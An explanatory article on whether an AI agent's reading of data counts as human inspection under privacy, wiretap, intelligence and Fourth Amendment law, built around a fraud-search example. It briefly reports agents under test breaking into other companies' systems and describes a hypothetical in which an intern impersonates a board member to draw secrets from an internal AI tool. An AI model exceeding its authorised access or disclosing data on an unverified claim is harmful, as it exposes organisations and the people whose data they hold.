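# Does an AI agent's access to data count as a human seeing it?

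## What it means for an AI agent to read data

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal through several steps, using tools such as search, files and email. An agent can go through every message in a company's mail archive without any employee opening one. Whether that counts as a human seeing the messages is disputed in surveillance, privacy and data protection law. Since before agents existed, lawyers and philosophers have argued over whether a machine that scans private data has acquired, searched or examined it when no person looks. The question has become pressing again because companies now give agents access to internal communications, credentials and other people's data, as Privacy International's *When AI agents act outside their remit* (2026) describes.

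Existing laws differ on whether an agent's reading is treated like a person's. The UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* governs interception by the police and intelligence services. Under section 263(7), "examination" of material obtained under a warrant means that the persons who receive the material read it, look at it or listen to it. On an ordinary reading of those words, an agent working alone does not examine the material. The first chapter of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *General provisions*, defines "processing" as any operation on personal data, "whether or not by automated means", and gives retrieval and consultation as examples. Under that definition, an agent that goes through a message has processed it, just as a clerk would have.

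The approach a rule takes can affect warrants, record-keeping, breach notices and professional confidentiality. If an agent's reading is a search, a police force may need a warrant before the agent opens a mailbox. Intelligence agencies must keep records of certain queries of their stored data, and the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court considered automated reading in a 2023 ruling. The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to" personal data and doesn't specify who or what gains access, so an operator might have to send breach notices if its agent opens the wrong files. After agents under test at OpenAI broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, Privacy International wrote that such access would raise serious legal questions if a person had carried it out. A lawyer or doctor who has promised to keep a file from outsiders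 needs to know whether an agent, or the company that runs its model, counts as an outsider.

### A running example

Suppose an organisation uses an agent to look for fraud in 100,000 messages. The agent reads all of them and keeps notes on 400. It shows 12 of the 400 to an investigator, who reads them. It puts three people on a watch list because of 3 other messages, and nobody looks at those messages or approves the entries. The remaining 385 survive only in the agent's notes, and the agent keeps no notes on the other 99,600. The organisation could be a police force, an intelligence agency or a private company, and different laws would apply to each.

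### From the file to the model

A language model produces text, so it relies on an ordinary program to open files. To request a file, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and what to apply it to. The program carries out the call and adds the file's contents to the next request it sends to the model. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a tutorial for programmers from the AI company Anthropic, gives code for an agent that works this way. The agent compares the organisms that scientists use in research on ageing, working from eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). When the model calls the reading tool with a document's name, the program returns the entire document and adds it to the model's context window.

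The context window is all the text a model can draw on while it generates a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory and distinguishes it from the data used in training. Reading a message does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so another customer's agent running on the same model can't draw on that message. That would change if someone trained a model on the transcripts. According to *API and data retention*, OpenAI and Anthropic both rule this out for data sent through their programming interfaces, unless the customer agrees.

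Once the text is in the window, the model converts each token into arrays of numbers and uses them to compute what to write next. Programmers call this reading, but the word does not necessarily mean that anything noticed or understood the text. The model usually keeps nothing between requests, so the program resends the conversation so far at every step. The model may therefore process a message dozens of times during a task even if the agent fetched it only once, which has no close parallel in a person reading a letter.

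An agent's tools can process data that never reaches the model. In He's code, the keyword search is ordinary software that scans the full text of every document, about 329,000 tokens, but it gives the model only the names of matching documents and one line from each, cut to 120 characters. A fraud agent might likewise use keywords to discard most of the messages before any reached the model. In the running example, though, the text of all 100,000 messages goes into the context window.

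They cannot all be there at once. Anthropic gives the capacity of its models' windows as up to one million tokens. If the messages average 300 tokens, the archive comes to 30 million, so the agent has to work in batches. He describes three ways of managing this:

- *Clearing* replaces the results of old tool calls with a short placeholder. The record that the agent made the call stays, but the text is gone from the window unless the agent fetches it again. By default clearing starts at 100,000 tokens and spares the three most recent tool uses.
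- *Compaction* replaces the whole transcript with a summary, by default at 150,000 tokens. Detail goes missing, including detail that later turns out to matter.
- *Memory* consists of notes that the agent writes to files outside the window and can load again in a later session.

So what the agent can still use at message 90,000 depends largely on the operator's settings and on what the agent happened to write down. Its notes on the 400 messages are memory in this sense. The text of the other 99,600 drops out of the context window as the work goes on.

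### What remains, and who can look at it

Text that has left the context window may still exist elsewhere. In He's example, the operator's program keeps the list of messages it sends to the model, including tool results. Hosted services keep similar records. Anthropic says that transcripts from its managed agents persist until the customer deletes them. It also stores transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines, for six years by default, if the customer's compliance system uses them. An administrator who opened a full transcript of the fraud search could read messages the agent had passed over and the investigator never asked for.

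The operator usually holds the notes too, since the customer controls where the memory files are stored. The notes can contain inferences as well as extracts. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, warns in *Data protection and privacy risks* that agents can infer new personal information at scale, including sensitive information that the task did not require. A note could record that an employee seems to have a gambling problem even though no message mentions one. If the inference is wrong and stays in memory, it can affect many later decisions.

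The company that supplies the model may also keep copies. By default, OpenAI logs prompts and responses for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and keeps the stored state of agents built on its service until the customer deletes it. Approved customers can arrange for it to keep less. OpenAI also caches arrays of numbers derived from the text, so that the model doesn't have to repeat the same computation. Nobody could read these arrays as they stand, and OpenAI discards them within 24 hours. If the agent sends data to an outside company's tool, that company's own retention rules apply.

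Which of the supplier's staff can read the logs varies. Anthropic requires conversations with its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, even for business customers that had arranged for no retention. For those customers, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that no staff can read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access, for example when automated systems flag something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Flagged material may be kept for up to two years.

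OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a stricter limit on human access. Automated systems look for patterns of misuse across many related requests and send staff only the category and severity of an alert. Staff do not receive the content even when the system flags it, except for images that may show child sexual abuse. The value of this commercial product depends on the distinction between a machine reading something and a person reading it. The software still has to process readable text to find patterns, so the guarantee is strong for customers who object only to people seeing their data but much weaker for those who object to the analysis itself.

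An AI agent sometimes reveals information to a person who shouldn't have it, because its output goes to whoever asked. Bloomberg Law's *Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a hypothetical intern who tells a company's AI tool that they are a board member and asks about acquisition targets. The tool answers from the minutes of past board meetings, so the intern learns the secret without opening the minutes.

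When an agent acts on data, people may see the result without seeing the data itself. A bank clerk or border officer who checks the watch list sees a name, and perhaps a reason, but not the message that led to the listing. The three people on the list may be affected because the agent read messages that no human has read.

### The stages of handling data

Legal rules usually apply to particular stages in the handling of data rather than to "seeing" it, and the names of these stages differ between statutes. The table gives a working list.

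| Stage | What it involves | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining | Getting hold of the data | The organisation copies or intercepts the 100,000 messages |
| Storing | Keeping it | The messages sit on a server, and later in transcripts |
| Organising | Sorting, labelling or translating it | The agent groups messages by sender or subject |
| Searching | Testing it against terms or criteria | The agent checks each message for signs of fraud |
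| Retrieving | Pulling particular items out of the store | The program copies messages into the context window |
| Inspecting | Taking in the content | The investigator reads 12 messages; for the rest, this is the point in dispute |
| Using | Acting on the information | The agent adds three people to the watch list |
| Disclosing | Passing it to someone else | The agent shows 12 messages to the investigator; others may consult the list |

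The GDPR's *General provisions* name most of these stages and treat them all as processing, so the boundaries between them matter little under the GDPR, but they often matter a great deal in surveillance law. In its 2021 judgment on British bulk interception, the European Court of Human Rights divided the process into four steps, which *Big Brother Watch v. UK (Eur. Ct. H.R. Grand Chamber)* (2022), a commentary on the case, quotes in full. First, an agency intercepts communications and keeps them for a time. Second, it applies selectors, such as email addresses, to what it has kept. Third, analysts examine the results. Fourth, the agency retains and uses the product, and may share it.

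In the scheme, machines narrow the material down and people read what is left. An AI agent does not fit this well. A selector only checks for a match, whereas the fraud agent assesses what each message is about, which is the kind of work the Court's third step assigns to analysts. The agent can also go straight from searching messages to using what it finds. For the three people on the watch list, no analyst examined the messages, so a safeguard that applies only at that step would not have protected them.

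### Intrusion and review

Asking whether anyone "saw" the data combines two questions. The first is about intrusion, and asks whether an agent's reading affects the people who wrote the messages as a person's reading would, so that the same protections should apply. The second is about review, and asks whether an agent's reading can satisfy a rule that requires a person to look at something.

European law on airline passengers contains a clear example of a review duty. Under Article 6 of Directive (EU) 2016/681 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2016), national units compare booking data with police databases and preset criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. A person must review each positive match individually "by non-automated means" before the unit passes it to authorities that might act on it. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* reports that the EU's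 Court of Justice has since tightened this duty by requiring member states to give their officers clear, precise and objective criteria for verifying a match. The directive covers only passenger data, but a similar rule for the fraud search would forbid the three watch-list entries, however accurate the agent was. Having a second agent check the first would not satisfy the rule, because that check would also be automated.

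FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms, requires them to review correspondence and keep evidence of the review. This duty is closer to the example because it concerns messages. According to the summary in Smarsh's *FINRA Rule 3110.07*, the evidence must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action that followed, and merely opening a message does not count as reviewing it. There is less guidance on agents. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider where to keep a "human in the loop" and how to monitor what agents access, but leaves the choice to them.

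A person can intrude on someone's privacy without reviewing anything. An investigator who opens a private email, glances at it and closes it has intruded on the sender but has not reviewed the message. An organisation that uses an agent to check staff email may want to claim both that nobody read the messages and that the firm reviewed every one. These claims do not strictly contradict each other, because privacy rules protect the people whose data it is, while a review duty is meant to ensure that someone accountable exercises judgement. But the organisation has to argue for each claim separately. It also cannot pass responsibility to the software, because in the ICO's view agents are not legal entities and the organisations that use them remain answerable for the processing.

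For the 99,600 messages without notes in the running example, intrusion is almost the only question, because nothing has happened to the people who wrote them except that a machine went through their mail. The three people on the watch list can object both that the agent read their messages and that no person did.

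## Acquisition, interception and collection

Someone has to obtain a message before anyone can search or read it. US wiretap statutes regulate this stage using the term "acquisition", while intelligence agencies have their own rules about "collection". Many early disputes were about tape recorders, which can capture a call that nobody ever plays back.

### The statutory definitions

The Wiretap Act of 1968 makes it a federal crime to intercept other people's communications without a court order or the consent of one party. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*, the offence includes using "a machine to capture" communications, and the penalties include up to five years in prison. The U.S. Code's *§ 2510. Definitions* defines "intercept" as the "aural or other acquisition of the contents" of a communication through an "electronic, mechanical, or other device". "Contents"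 includes any information about the communication's "substance, purport, or meaning".

Only a person can commit the offence, and the Act's list of persons covers individuals, companies and government employees but not software. If an organisation used an AI agent to tap live email, the organisation would be the interceptor and the agent would be part of the device it used. The interception must also be intentional. Separate offences apply to anyone who discloses or uses the contents of a communication knowing, or having reason to know, that they came from an illegal interception.

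The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 governs surveillance for intelligence purposes inside the United States. The U.S. Code's *§ 1801. Definitions* gives four meanings of "electronic surveillance". Three begin with the acquisition of the contents of a wire or radio communication "by an electronic, mechanical, or other surveillance device", and the fourth covers other monitoring by such a device. Each meaning has conditions. For example, a wire communication to or from someone in the United States counts if the device acquires it there and no party has consented. FISA also defines "contents" more broadly than the Wiretap Act does. It includes the identity of the parties and the fact that they communicated, so a program that logged only who wrote to whom could be acquiring contents. The Department of Justice's *1077. Electronic Surveillance* notes that Congress meant the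 definition to cover more than the interception of words.

Neither statute defines "acquisition", and neither definition mentions a human reader. FISA's wording fits a machine working alone rather well, because it describes acquisition by a device. Until 1986, the Wiretap Act was harder to apply to machines because it covered only "aural acquisition", which could be taken to mean that somebody had to hear something.

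### Recordings that nobody plays

In *United States v. Pasquale Falcone* (1974), the court held that police did not intercept communications by using a pen register, a device that records the numbers dialled from a telephone. It reasoned that an aural acquisition "engages the sense of hearing", which a pen register lacks. The result was easy to defend because a pen register captures no speech, but the same reasoning would have exempted a tape recorder, which has no sense of hearing either.

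An older Second Circuit decision, *United States v. Gruber* (1941), supported the opposite view. It was decided under the statute that preceded the Wiretap Act, after government agents had attached a recording machine to an extension telephone. "The recording was the interception," the court wrote, and playing it back to the agents was a separate act of divulging. The court added that a person could divulge a message without having listened to it or understood it.

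In 1976 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered when acquisition occurs. Police in Dade County, Florida, had stopped a car after a tip-off and found cocaine, firearms and two cassette tapes. One of the men in the car, Charles Kabbaby, told them there was nothing on the tapes. The police played the tapes at the station without a warrant and heard Kabbaby on the telephone to "Freddy", who turned out to be Frederick Turk. Turk later denied to a grand jury that he had ever dealt in drugs. Prosecutors played the tape at his perjury trial, and the jury convicted him. Turk argued that the police had intercepted his call by listening to the recording.

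Judge Goldberg disagreed in *United States v. Turk* (1976). In his view, Kabbaby had intercepted the call when he recorded it, lawfully because he was a party to it, and replaying the tape was not a second interception. If each replay counted as one, a single recording could lead to innumerable violations, and liability might depend on whether the listener remembered what they heard. Goldberg wrote that when someone hides a recorder in a room, the acquisition occurs when the recording is made, since the recorder can be "the agent of the ear".

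He left open the possibility, however, that a court might require two steps, capture by the device and then hearing by the person responsible. He called it "a nice question" whether there had been an acquisition if someone destroyed a tape before anyone could hear it, and the case did not require an answer. Listening could also still be unlawful on other grounds. The court found that playing the tape had violated the Fourth Amendment, which has its own test for what counts as a search, although it let the conviction stand.

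The Fourth Circuit came close to Goldberg's unanswered question in a case about a factory in Charleston, South Carolina. In 1989 the Robert Bosch Corporation used a machine called a voice logger to record several telephone lines around the clock, hoping to catch people who phoned in bomb threats. It reused the reels every week. Bosch's security officials testified that no threats came in and that they had heard, at most, parts of calls during maintenance. Beverly Sanders, a guard who had not known about the machine, sued.

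Judge Russell (1995), in *Sanders v. Robert Bosch Corporation*, held that recording a telephone conversation "alone constitutes" an acquisition. Bosch had contested this in its briefs but dropped the point at oral argument, so the court did not have to address the opposing argument. The Tenth Circuit still repeated the Fourth Circuit's wording in 2017. The dispute in *Sanders* was mostly about whether Bosch had a business excuse. The majority thought secret, continuous recording went too far, while a dissenting judge thought it was a reasonable response to a history of bomb threats.

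Sanders lost on a different point, which concerned a microphone in the guards' office. After Bosch switched the logger off, a design fault left the microphone transmitting to the control room, where anyone who turned up the volume could have listened. There was no evidence that anyone had listened or recorded anything. Russell held that Bosch had never acquired the contents of those conversations, and that any interception would have been unintentional anyway.

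An AI agent's reading is more like the tape than the forgotten microphone, because a transcript usually survives. Even if the operator deletes the transcript, a note that a message looks fraudulent is information about the message's "substance, purport, or meaning". The hard case is a message that the agent processes without keeping a note or transcript. No one could play the message back, but the model, unlike the microphone, has analysed what it was about.

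A later ruling, *Noel v. Hall*, suggests that this would still be an acquisition. Sandra Hall had found tapes of her telephone calls in a mobile home that Eric Noel occupied. A friend listened to the tapes and copied them for a lawyer, and Noel sued the lawyer for arranging an interception. Judge Reinhardt (2009) rejected the claim. Quoting an earlier case, he wrote that acquisition occurs when someone's words are "captured or redirected in any way", and that the rules on use and disclosure govern listening to or copying a recording afterwards. On this reading, the interception happens when the machine captures the words, and it hardly matters when, or whether, a person listens.

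### Messages in transit and messages in storage

Email raised a further difficulty, because computers store messages briefly at each step on the way to their destination. Bradford Councilman was vice president of Interloc, a listing service for rare books that also provided email addresses to book dealers. According to the indictment, he had staff change the server's delivery software in January 1998 so that it copied every message from Amazon to the dealers before delivering it, and put the copies in a mailbox he could open. He and his colleagues routinely read the copied messages, which numbered in the thousands, hoping to gain a commercial advantage.

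Councilman argued that the messages were in "electronic storage" when the software copied them, so they were no longer communications that anyone could intercept. A district court and a divided appeals panel agreed, but the full First Circuit reversed them in *United States v. Councilman* (2005). Judge Lipez wrote for the court that an electronic communication includes "transient electronic storage that is intrinsic to the communication process" (quoted in the Internet Law Treatise's *United States v. Councilman*).

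Nobody suggested that the copying fell outside the Act because software had done it. In his account of the facts, Lipez describes the program itself as intercepting the messages before the dealers could read them. But *Councilman* is weaker authority on unread copies than *Sanders*, because people at Interloc read the mail and the indictment also charged a conspiracy to use and disclose it.

Interception still depends on when the communication is acquired. The Department of Justice's *1046. Definition—"Intercept"*, citing *Turk*, limits interception to taking part in a "contemporaneous acquisition" of the communication. Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of CIPA and Wiretap Act Claims* (2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of a suit against a platform that celebrities use to text their fans, partly because the platform had not acquired the plaintiff's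 message in transit.

How an AI agent is connected to the mail may therefore matter more than how well it understands the messages. An agent that receives a copy of each message as it passes through the server is in much the same position as Interloc's software. An agent that opens the same messages in an archive a week later probably does not intercept them, although the Stored Communications Act, another federal statute, may restrict who can give it access.

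### Gmail and the defence that no human looked

*In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation* (2013), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, was a clear test of automated reading. The plaintiffs alleged that Google scanned emails to place advertisements and build profiles of users, and that the profiling scans eventually covered people who saw no advertisements. Some plaintiffs had never accepted Google's terms because they had no Gmail accounts and had only written to people with one.

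Google (2013) asked the court to dismiss the case, saying that the scanning was "completely automated and involves no human review" (*Google Must Face Most Claims in Gmail Wiretap Lawsuit*, 2013). It used this fact to support a narrower argument about the Wiretap Act's definition of "device", which excludes equipment that a provider uses "in the ordinary course of its business" (Balasubramani, *Wiretap Claims Against Gmail Scanning Survive Motion to Dismiss*, 2013). If scanning was an ordinary part of running an email service, Google used no "device" and so intercepted nothing.

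Judge Lucy Koh let most of the case go ahead. She read the exception narrowly and found that the alleged interceptions were not "instrumental to the provision of email services" (quoted in CDRinfo's *Google To Face Suit Over Scanning of Messages in Gmail*). She also refused to dismiss the case on the ground of consent. Google's disclosures had not been clear enough for its own users, according to Inside Privacy's *Court Denies Google's Motion to Dismiss Gmail Wiretap Claims*. EPIC's *Court Rules that Gmail Case Can Go Forward* (2013) quotes her as saying she could not conclude that "any party" had agreed to Google's "reading" of email to build profiles or target advertising.

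*What's in Your Privacy Policy* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2013) points out that the ruling did not find Google liable, because at that stage the court had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. But the court allowed a wiretap claim to proceed when the only alleged reader was a machine. Koh distinguished between types of scanning by their purpose. A spam filter and an advertising scanner may process the same words without any employee seeing them, but under her approach only the filter is clearly part of providing email.

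Koh took the same view when a new plaintiff sued in *Matera v. Google Inc* (2016). Courthouse News reports that she held that scanning for advertising was neither necessary nor intrinsic to delivering email. Google then proposed a settlement that would let it scan messages for advertising only after they reached the inbox, but Koh declined to approve it in 2017. The people whose mail Google scanned might have noticed little difference, but the change would have moved the scanning from transit, where the Wiretap Act applies, to storage.

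### Wiretap suits against AI vendors

Companies now use AI tools to transcribe calls, take orders and suggest replies to their staff, and customers have begun to sue the suppliers. In these cases it is usually assumed that software can intercept a call, and the dispute is over whether the supplier is an outsider to the conversation. Federal law allows a recording if one party consents, so the business's own consent is usually enough. Many plaintiffs therefore rely on the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), which requires everyone's consent. Section 631 of that law forbids outsiders to read, or try to learn, the contents of a message in transit. But a business doesn't count as eavesdropping on its own conversation, and its supplier may be able to rely on the same rule.

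Courts disagree about when a software supplier counts as an extension of the company that uses its software. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal court in California considered software that recorded people's visits to a diet company's website. The court treated the supplier as an extension of the company, much like the maker of a tape recorder, because the plaintiffs had not alleged that the supplier used the recordings for itself.

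*Javier v. Assurance IQ* concerned a similar product. As Privacy Security Academy's *Minimize Risk Prepare for a Data Privacy Lawsuit* (2022) recounts, a man answered questions about his medical history on an insurance website while a supplier's program captured "every second of his interaction" and made a video of it. In 2023 Judge Charles Breyer held that what mattered was whether the supplier was *capable* of using the data for its own purposes, whether or not it had done so. His main reason was textual. Section 631 prohibits using an intercepted message in a separate clause, so requiring proof of use under the clause about reading would make one of the two redundant. (Goldberg's argument in *Turk* had a similar form.)

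*Ambriz v. Google* (2025) applied this capability test to AI. People who called companies such as Verizon and Hulu alleged that Google's customer service software had listened to their calls, transcribed them in real time and suggested answers to human staff. Google argued that it was only supplying a tool, and that its terms barred it from training models on the calls unless its client agreed. Judge Rita Lin let the claim proceed because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google could use the data to improve its models. Under the capability test, they did not have to show that it had done so.

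Later in 2025 another judge in the same district allowed a claim to proceed against ConverseNow, whose AI assistant takes telephone orders for pizza restaurants. That complaint was stronger because it alleged that the company actually used callers' data to improve its products. A suit filed in August 2025 against Otter, whose AI tool takes notes in online meetings, makes a similar allegation on behalf of people who had no account with the company.

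There are two arguments for the capability test. Customers can rarely find out what a supplier does with recordings before they sue, and someone who doesn't want strangers listening may object before the strangers have done anything with what they heard. But almost any company that processes readable text on its own servers could use that text if it chose to, so the test could make nearly every cloud service an eavesdropper. A supplier's promise not to use the data also counts for little under the test. The promises about training that OpenAI and Anthropic make to users of their programming interfaces are much like the one that failed to end the case against Google.

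Such claims can still fail because of timing. In October 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled against a plaintiff who complained that a clinic's website had sent her data to Meta, because the evidence did not show that Meta had read the data while it was in transit. Timing makes software that transcribes a call as people speak more vulnerable to such claims than an agent that reads the transcript the next day.

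### When intelligence agencies "collect"

Intelligence agencies have treated collection as starting much later than the courts have. A 1982 Defense Department regulation, DoD 5240.1-R, set out when military intelligence bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), could collect information about Americans. Information counted as "collected" only when it had been "received for use by an employee" of an intelligence component in the course of official duties. Data acquired electronically counted only once it had been "processed into intelligible form", so an agency could store an intercepted signal on its computers without having "collected" it.

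The NSA's own directive on signals intelligence, USSID 18, defines collection differently, as the intentional tasking or selection of identified communications for later processing aimed at reporting them or keeping them on file. Selection means entering something like a name or telephone number into a scanning system to pick out messages of interest. The directive defines "interception" separately, as acquiring a communication and processing its contents into intelligible form. Neither definition requires a person to read the message, but under both, the agency can obtain raw material without having "collected" or "intercepted" it.

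The gap between these meanings and ordinary English became a public controversy in 2013. In March, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". In June, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA was obtaining records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. Clapper explained in a television interview that he had been thinking of a library, where collecting someone's data would mean taking a book off the shelf, opening it and reading it. He later apologised to the Senate Intelligence Committee for an answer he called "clearly erroneous", and said he had not had the telephone records programme in mind.

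Civil liberties groups objected that, under definitions like these, an agency could copy communications, store them and search them by keyword before it had "collected" anything. Any safeguard that began at collection would start too late for people whose messages were already stored. In *Indiscriminate Data Surveillance*, Friedman and Citron (2024) argue more broadly against leaving the gathering stage unregulated. They write mainly about police forces, which acquire huge amounts of personal data with the help of private companies. They want elected bodies to authorise such programmes openly before the data is gathered, with evidence that collection serves its purpose, limits on retention and review by the courts. They accept that the police may need some of this data and do not call for a ban on all bulk collection.

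There was a practical reason for a late starting point. An agency often can't tell whether a scrambled signal concerns an American until it has processed the signal, so rules about Americans are hard to apply any earlier. An internal definition can't override a statute, however. Where FISA applies, the government has to comply from the moment of acquisition, and FISA requires separate procedures to limit acquisition, retention and dissemination. The critics' objection is strongest for material outside FISA, such as much of what the NSA gathers abroad, where internal rules provide more of the protection.

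The Defense Department largely gave up the old definition in 2016. Under its new manual, DoD Manual 5240.01, information is collected when an intelligence component receives it, even if no employee handles it and the component doesn't keep it. Information is not collected if it only passes momentarily through a component's computers, or if an employee views it on the internet but does not copy, save or use it. For most stored data, the more important question is then what the agency may do with it later, including when a machine's search of it counts as a query.

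### What each definition counts in the running example

In the fraud search, the agent read 100,000 messages, kept notes on 400, showed 12 to an investigator and used 3 others to put people on a watch list. The table applies each definition as if the rule covered the organisation.

| Definition | What counts | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretap Act, messages copied in transit | All 100,000, when the system captures them | Consent, a court order or the ordinary-course exception may apply |
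| Wiretap Act, messages read from an archive | None through the agent's reading | If an illegal interception filled the archive, showing the 12 may be disclosure and listing people because of the 3 may be use |
| FISA | All 100,000, when a device acquires them | Location, consent and expectations of privacy; for mail already in storage, the wire definitions may not fit |
| CIPA, capability test | Every message the model's supplier can read in transit and could use for itself | How much weight a contractual promise carries |
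| CIPA, actual-use test | Only messages the supplier uses for itself | What counts as the supplier's own purpose |
| 1982 Defense Department rule | The 12, and perhaps far more | Whether staff "receive" messages that they hand to an agent |
| 2016 Defense Department manual | All 100,000, on receipt | The exception for momentary passage |
| USSID 18 | Messages picked out for reporting or filing, probably the 400 | Whether an agent's judgement counts as "selection" |
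| Clapper's comparison | The 12 | Whether an agent can open a book |

The 1982 rule is the hardest to apply. An agency could argue that its employees received only the 12 messages the investigator read. If that argument succeeded, three people would be on a watch list because of messages that, under the rule, the agency never collected. But the rule also treated volunteered information as collected once an employee officially accepted it for the agency's use, and an officer who loads 100,000 messages into an agent has arguably accepted all of them in this way.

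## Search under the Fourth Amendment

In *Turk*, playing the tape was a search even though it was not an interception. When a machine handles private data, a court may have to decide whether a search occurs when the data is captured, when a person learns something from it, or at some point in between.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have usually found a search when the government intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Police looking for evidence of a crime then generally need a warrant. A magistrate can issue a warrant only if there is probable cause, and the warrant must specifically describe what the police may search. If their conduct is neither a search nor a seizure, the Amendment doesn't restrict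 it.

The Amendment binds only the government and those acting on its behalf, so it doesn't apply to a company that uses an AI agent to process its staff's email. *Reconsidering Two US Constitutional Doctrines* (2024), a book chapter on robots, argues that the Amendment's text and history support applying it to private actors too, whether human or robotic, but courts have not accepted this argument.

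### Kerr's exposure test

The law professor Orin Kerr argued in *Searches and Seizures in a Digital World* (2005) that copying or scanning data is not in itself a search. He was writing about seized computers. A forensic analyst typically copies the whole hard drive and then uses software to look for evidence on the copy. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The government searches something when it brings hidden information into view. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), a police officer moved a turntable slightly to read its serial number, and the Supreme Court held that this was a search.
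2. Nobody can see the data on a disk directly. A person learns it only when a computer retrieves it and sends it to a screen or another output device.
3. Copying the disk, or running software over it, shows nothing to anyone.
4. So a search of data occurs when a computer exposes the data, or information about it, to possible human observation. The search extends only to what the computer exposes.

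Treating a file as searched only when a person opens it both limits and helps the police. An analyst who opens one file has searched only that file, so opening each further file needs its own justification. But software can go through the entire disk beforehand without a search taking place.

*United States v. Karo* (1984) gives the first step some support. Drug agents arranged for a suspect to receive a can of ether with a radio beeper hidden inside. The Supreme Court held that handing over the can was not a search, because it gave the agents no information, but that monitoring the beeper inside a private house was a search, because it revealed something about the interior. The third step is more vulnerable now than in 2005, when forensic software mostly matched words and file types and an analyst had to work out what the files meant. An AI agent can do much of that analysis before anything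 appears on a screen.

In 2005, Kerr thought that copying data was not a seizure, since the owner still has the original. He changed his mind in *Fourth Amendment Seizures of Computer Data* (2010), where he argued that the government generally seizes data when it copies material that no official has yet observed, because the copy preserves the data for later use. On that view, police who copy someone's email may need a warrant even if only a machine ever reads the copy.

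### Measuring the size of a scan

If software goes through a billion records and returns five, it is hard to say how much the police have searched, and the answer can decide a case. As Kerr (2026) points out in *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, the law leaves police unsupervised if there is no search, ordinarily requires a warrant for a small search, and forbids a limitless one.

Kerr considers three possible measures: the size of the database, the filter setting and the filter's output. In a geofence warrant, for example, the police draw a boundary around a crime scene, and a technology company has to tell them which phones were inside it at the time. The database may cover hundreds of millions of people, the filter setting is the boundary and the time period, and the output might be a list of nineteen phones.

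Kerr argues for measuring a search mainly by the filter's setting, because the setting determines what a person can learn from the result. A list of nineteen account numbers reveals little by itself. Once an officer knows the setting, the list shows that nineteen people were near a robbery and implies that other people in the database were not. An empty list would also be informative. Kerr therefore counts what a scan reveals both explicitly and implicitly, and gives no weight to how much raw data passed through the filter. He still holds, as he did in 2005, that human observation makes a scan a search. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a student note on foreign intelligence surveillance, argues for a similar test of human observability.

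Kerr evaluates artificial intelligence queries, as well as geofence warrants and requests for everyone who searched for a particular phrase. His general test implies that the AI is part of the filter rather than an observer. But the filter's setting may be hard to state. An officer who knows a geofence's boundary knows exactly what it means for a phone to be missing from the results. If an agent is instructed to "look for signs of fraud", it has to decide what counts as a sign, so an officer who knows the instruction can't be sure what it means when the agent doesn't report a message.

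### Tests that reveal only contraband

Under another line of cases, police can sometimes learn a hidden fact without conducting a search. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Supreme Court wrote that a trained dog's sniff of luggage "discloses only the presence or absence of narcotics" and leaves the bag's other contents unseen. The Court extended this reasoning in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984) to a chemical test that showed whether a white powder was cocaine, and in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) to a dog that sniffed around a car during a traffic stop. The Court reasoned that because nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing contraband, a test that reveals only contraband does not intrude on any such interest.

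A drug dog presumably smells the clothes and shampoo in a suitcase, but it alerts only to drugs. Only what the officer learns matters. A police force could make the same argument about an AI agent. The agent might understand every message in a mailbox, but if it reported only "yes" or "no" for each one, an officer would learn one fact about each message.

But most evidence isn't contraband. A person can lawfully possess an email that helps prove a fraud, and an invoice or a joke about falsifying accounts may be incriminating in one context and innocent in another. In *Digital Dog Sniffers* (2025), Park makes this objection to software that searches private messages for drug deals. Dealers use slang and code words, so the software has to infer intent from context and will expose lawful conversations along with criminal ones. Park thinks the contraband rule best fits exact matching against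 known images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal to possess in almost any context.

Dissenting in *Caballes*, Justice Souter argued that dogs make errors, so an alert can lead police to open a bag that contains only private belongings. An agent looking for fraud will also raise false alarms, and each one could expose an innocent person's message to an investigator. An agent also usually gives more than a yes-or-no answer. It writes notes and summaries, and someone can ask it what else the messages contained. The rule could probably cover an agent that looked only for material it is illegal to possess, gave a one-word answer and kept nothing else, but such an agent would add little to the file-matching software that companies already use.

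### When software flags a file and police open it

Google, Microsoft and other providers scan users' files for images of child sexual abuse. As Park explains, the software usually calculates a hash, a number that works like a fingerprint for a file, and compares it with the hashes of known illegal images. Federal law requires providers to report matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. NCMEC received more than 36 million reports in 2023. Because the law doesn't require providers to look for these images, every federal appeals court that has considered the point has treated them as private parties, whose scanning falls outside the Fourth Amendment.

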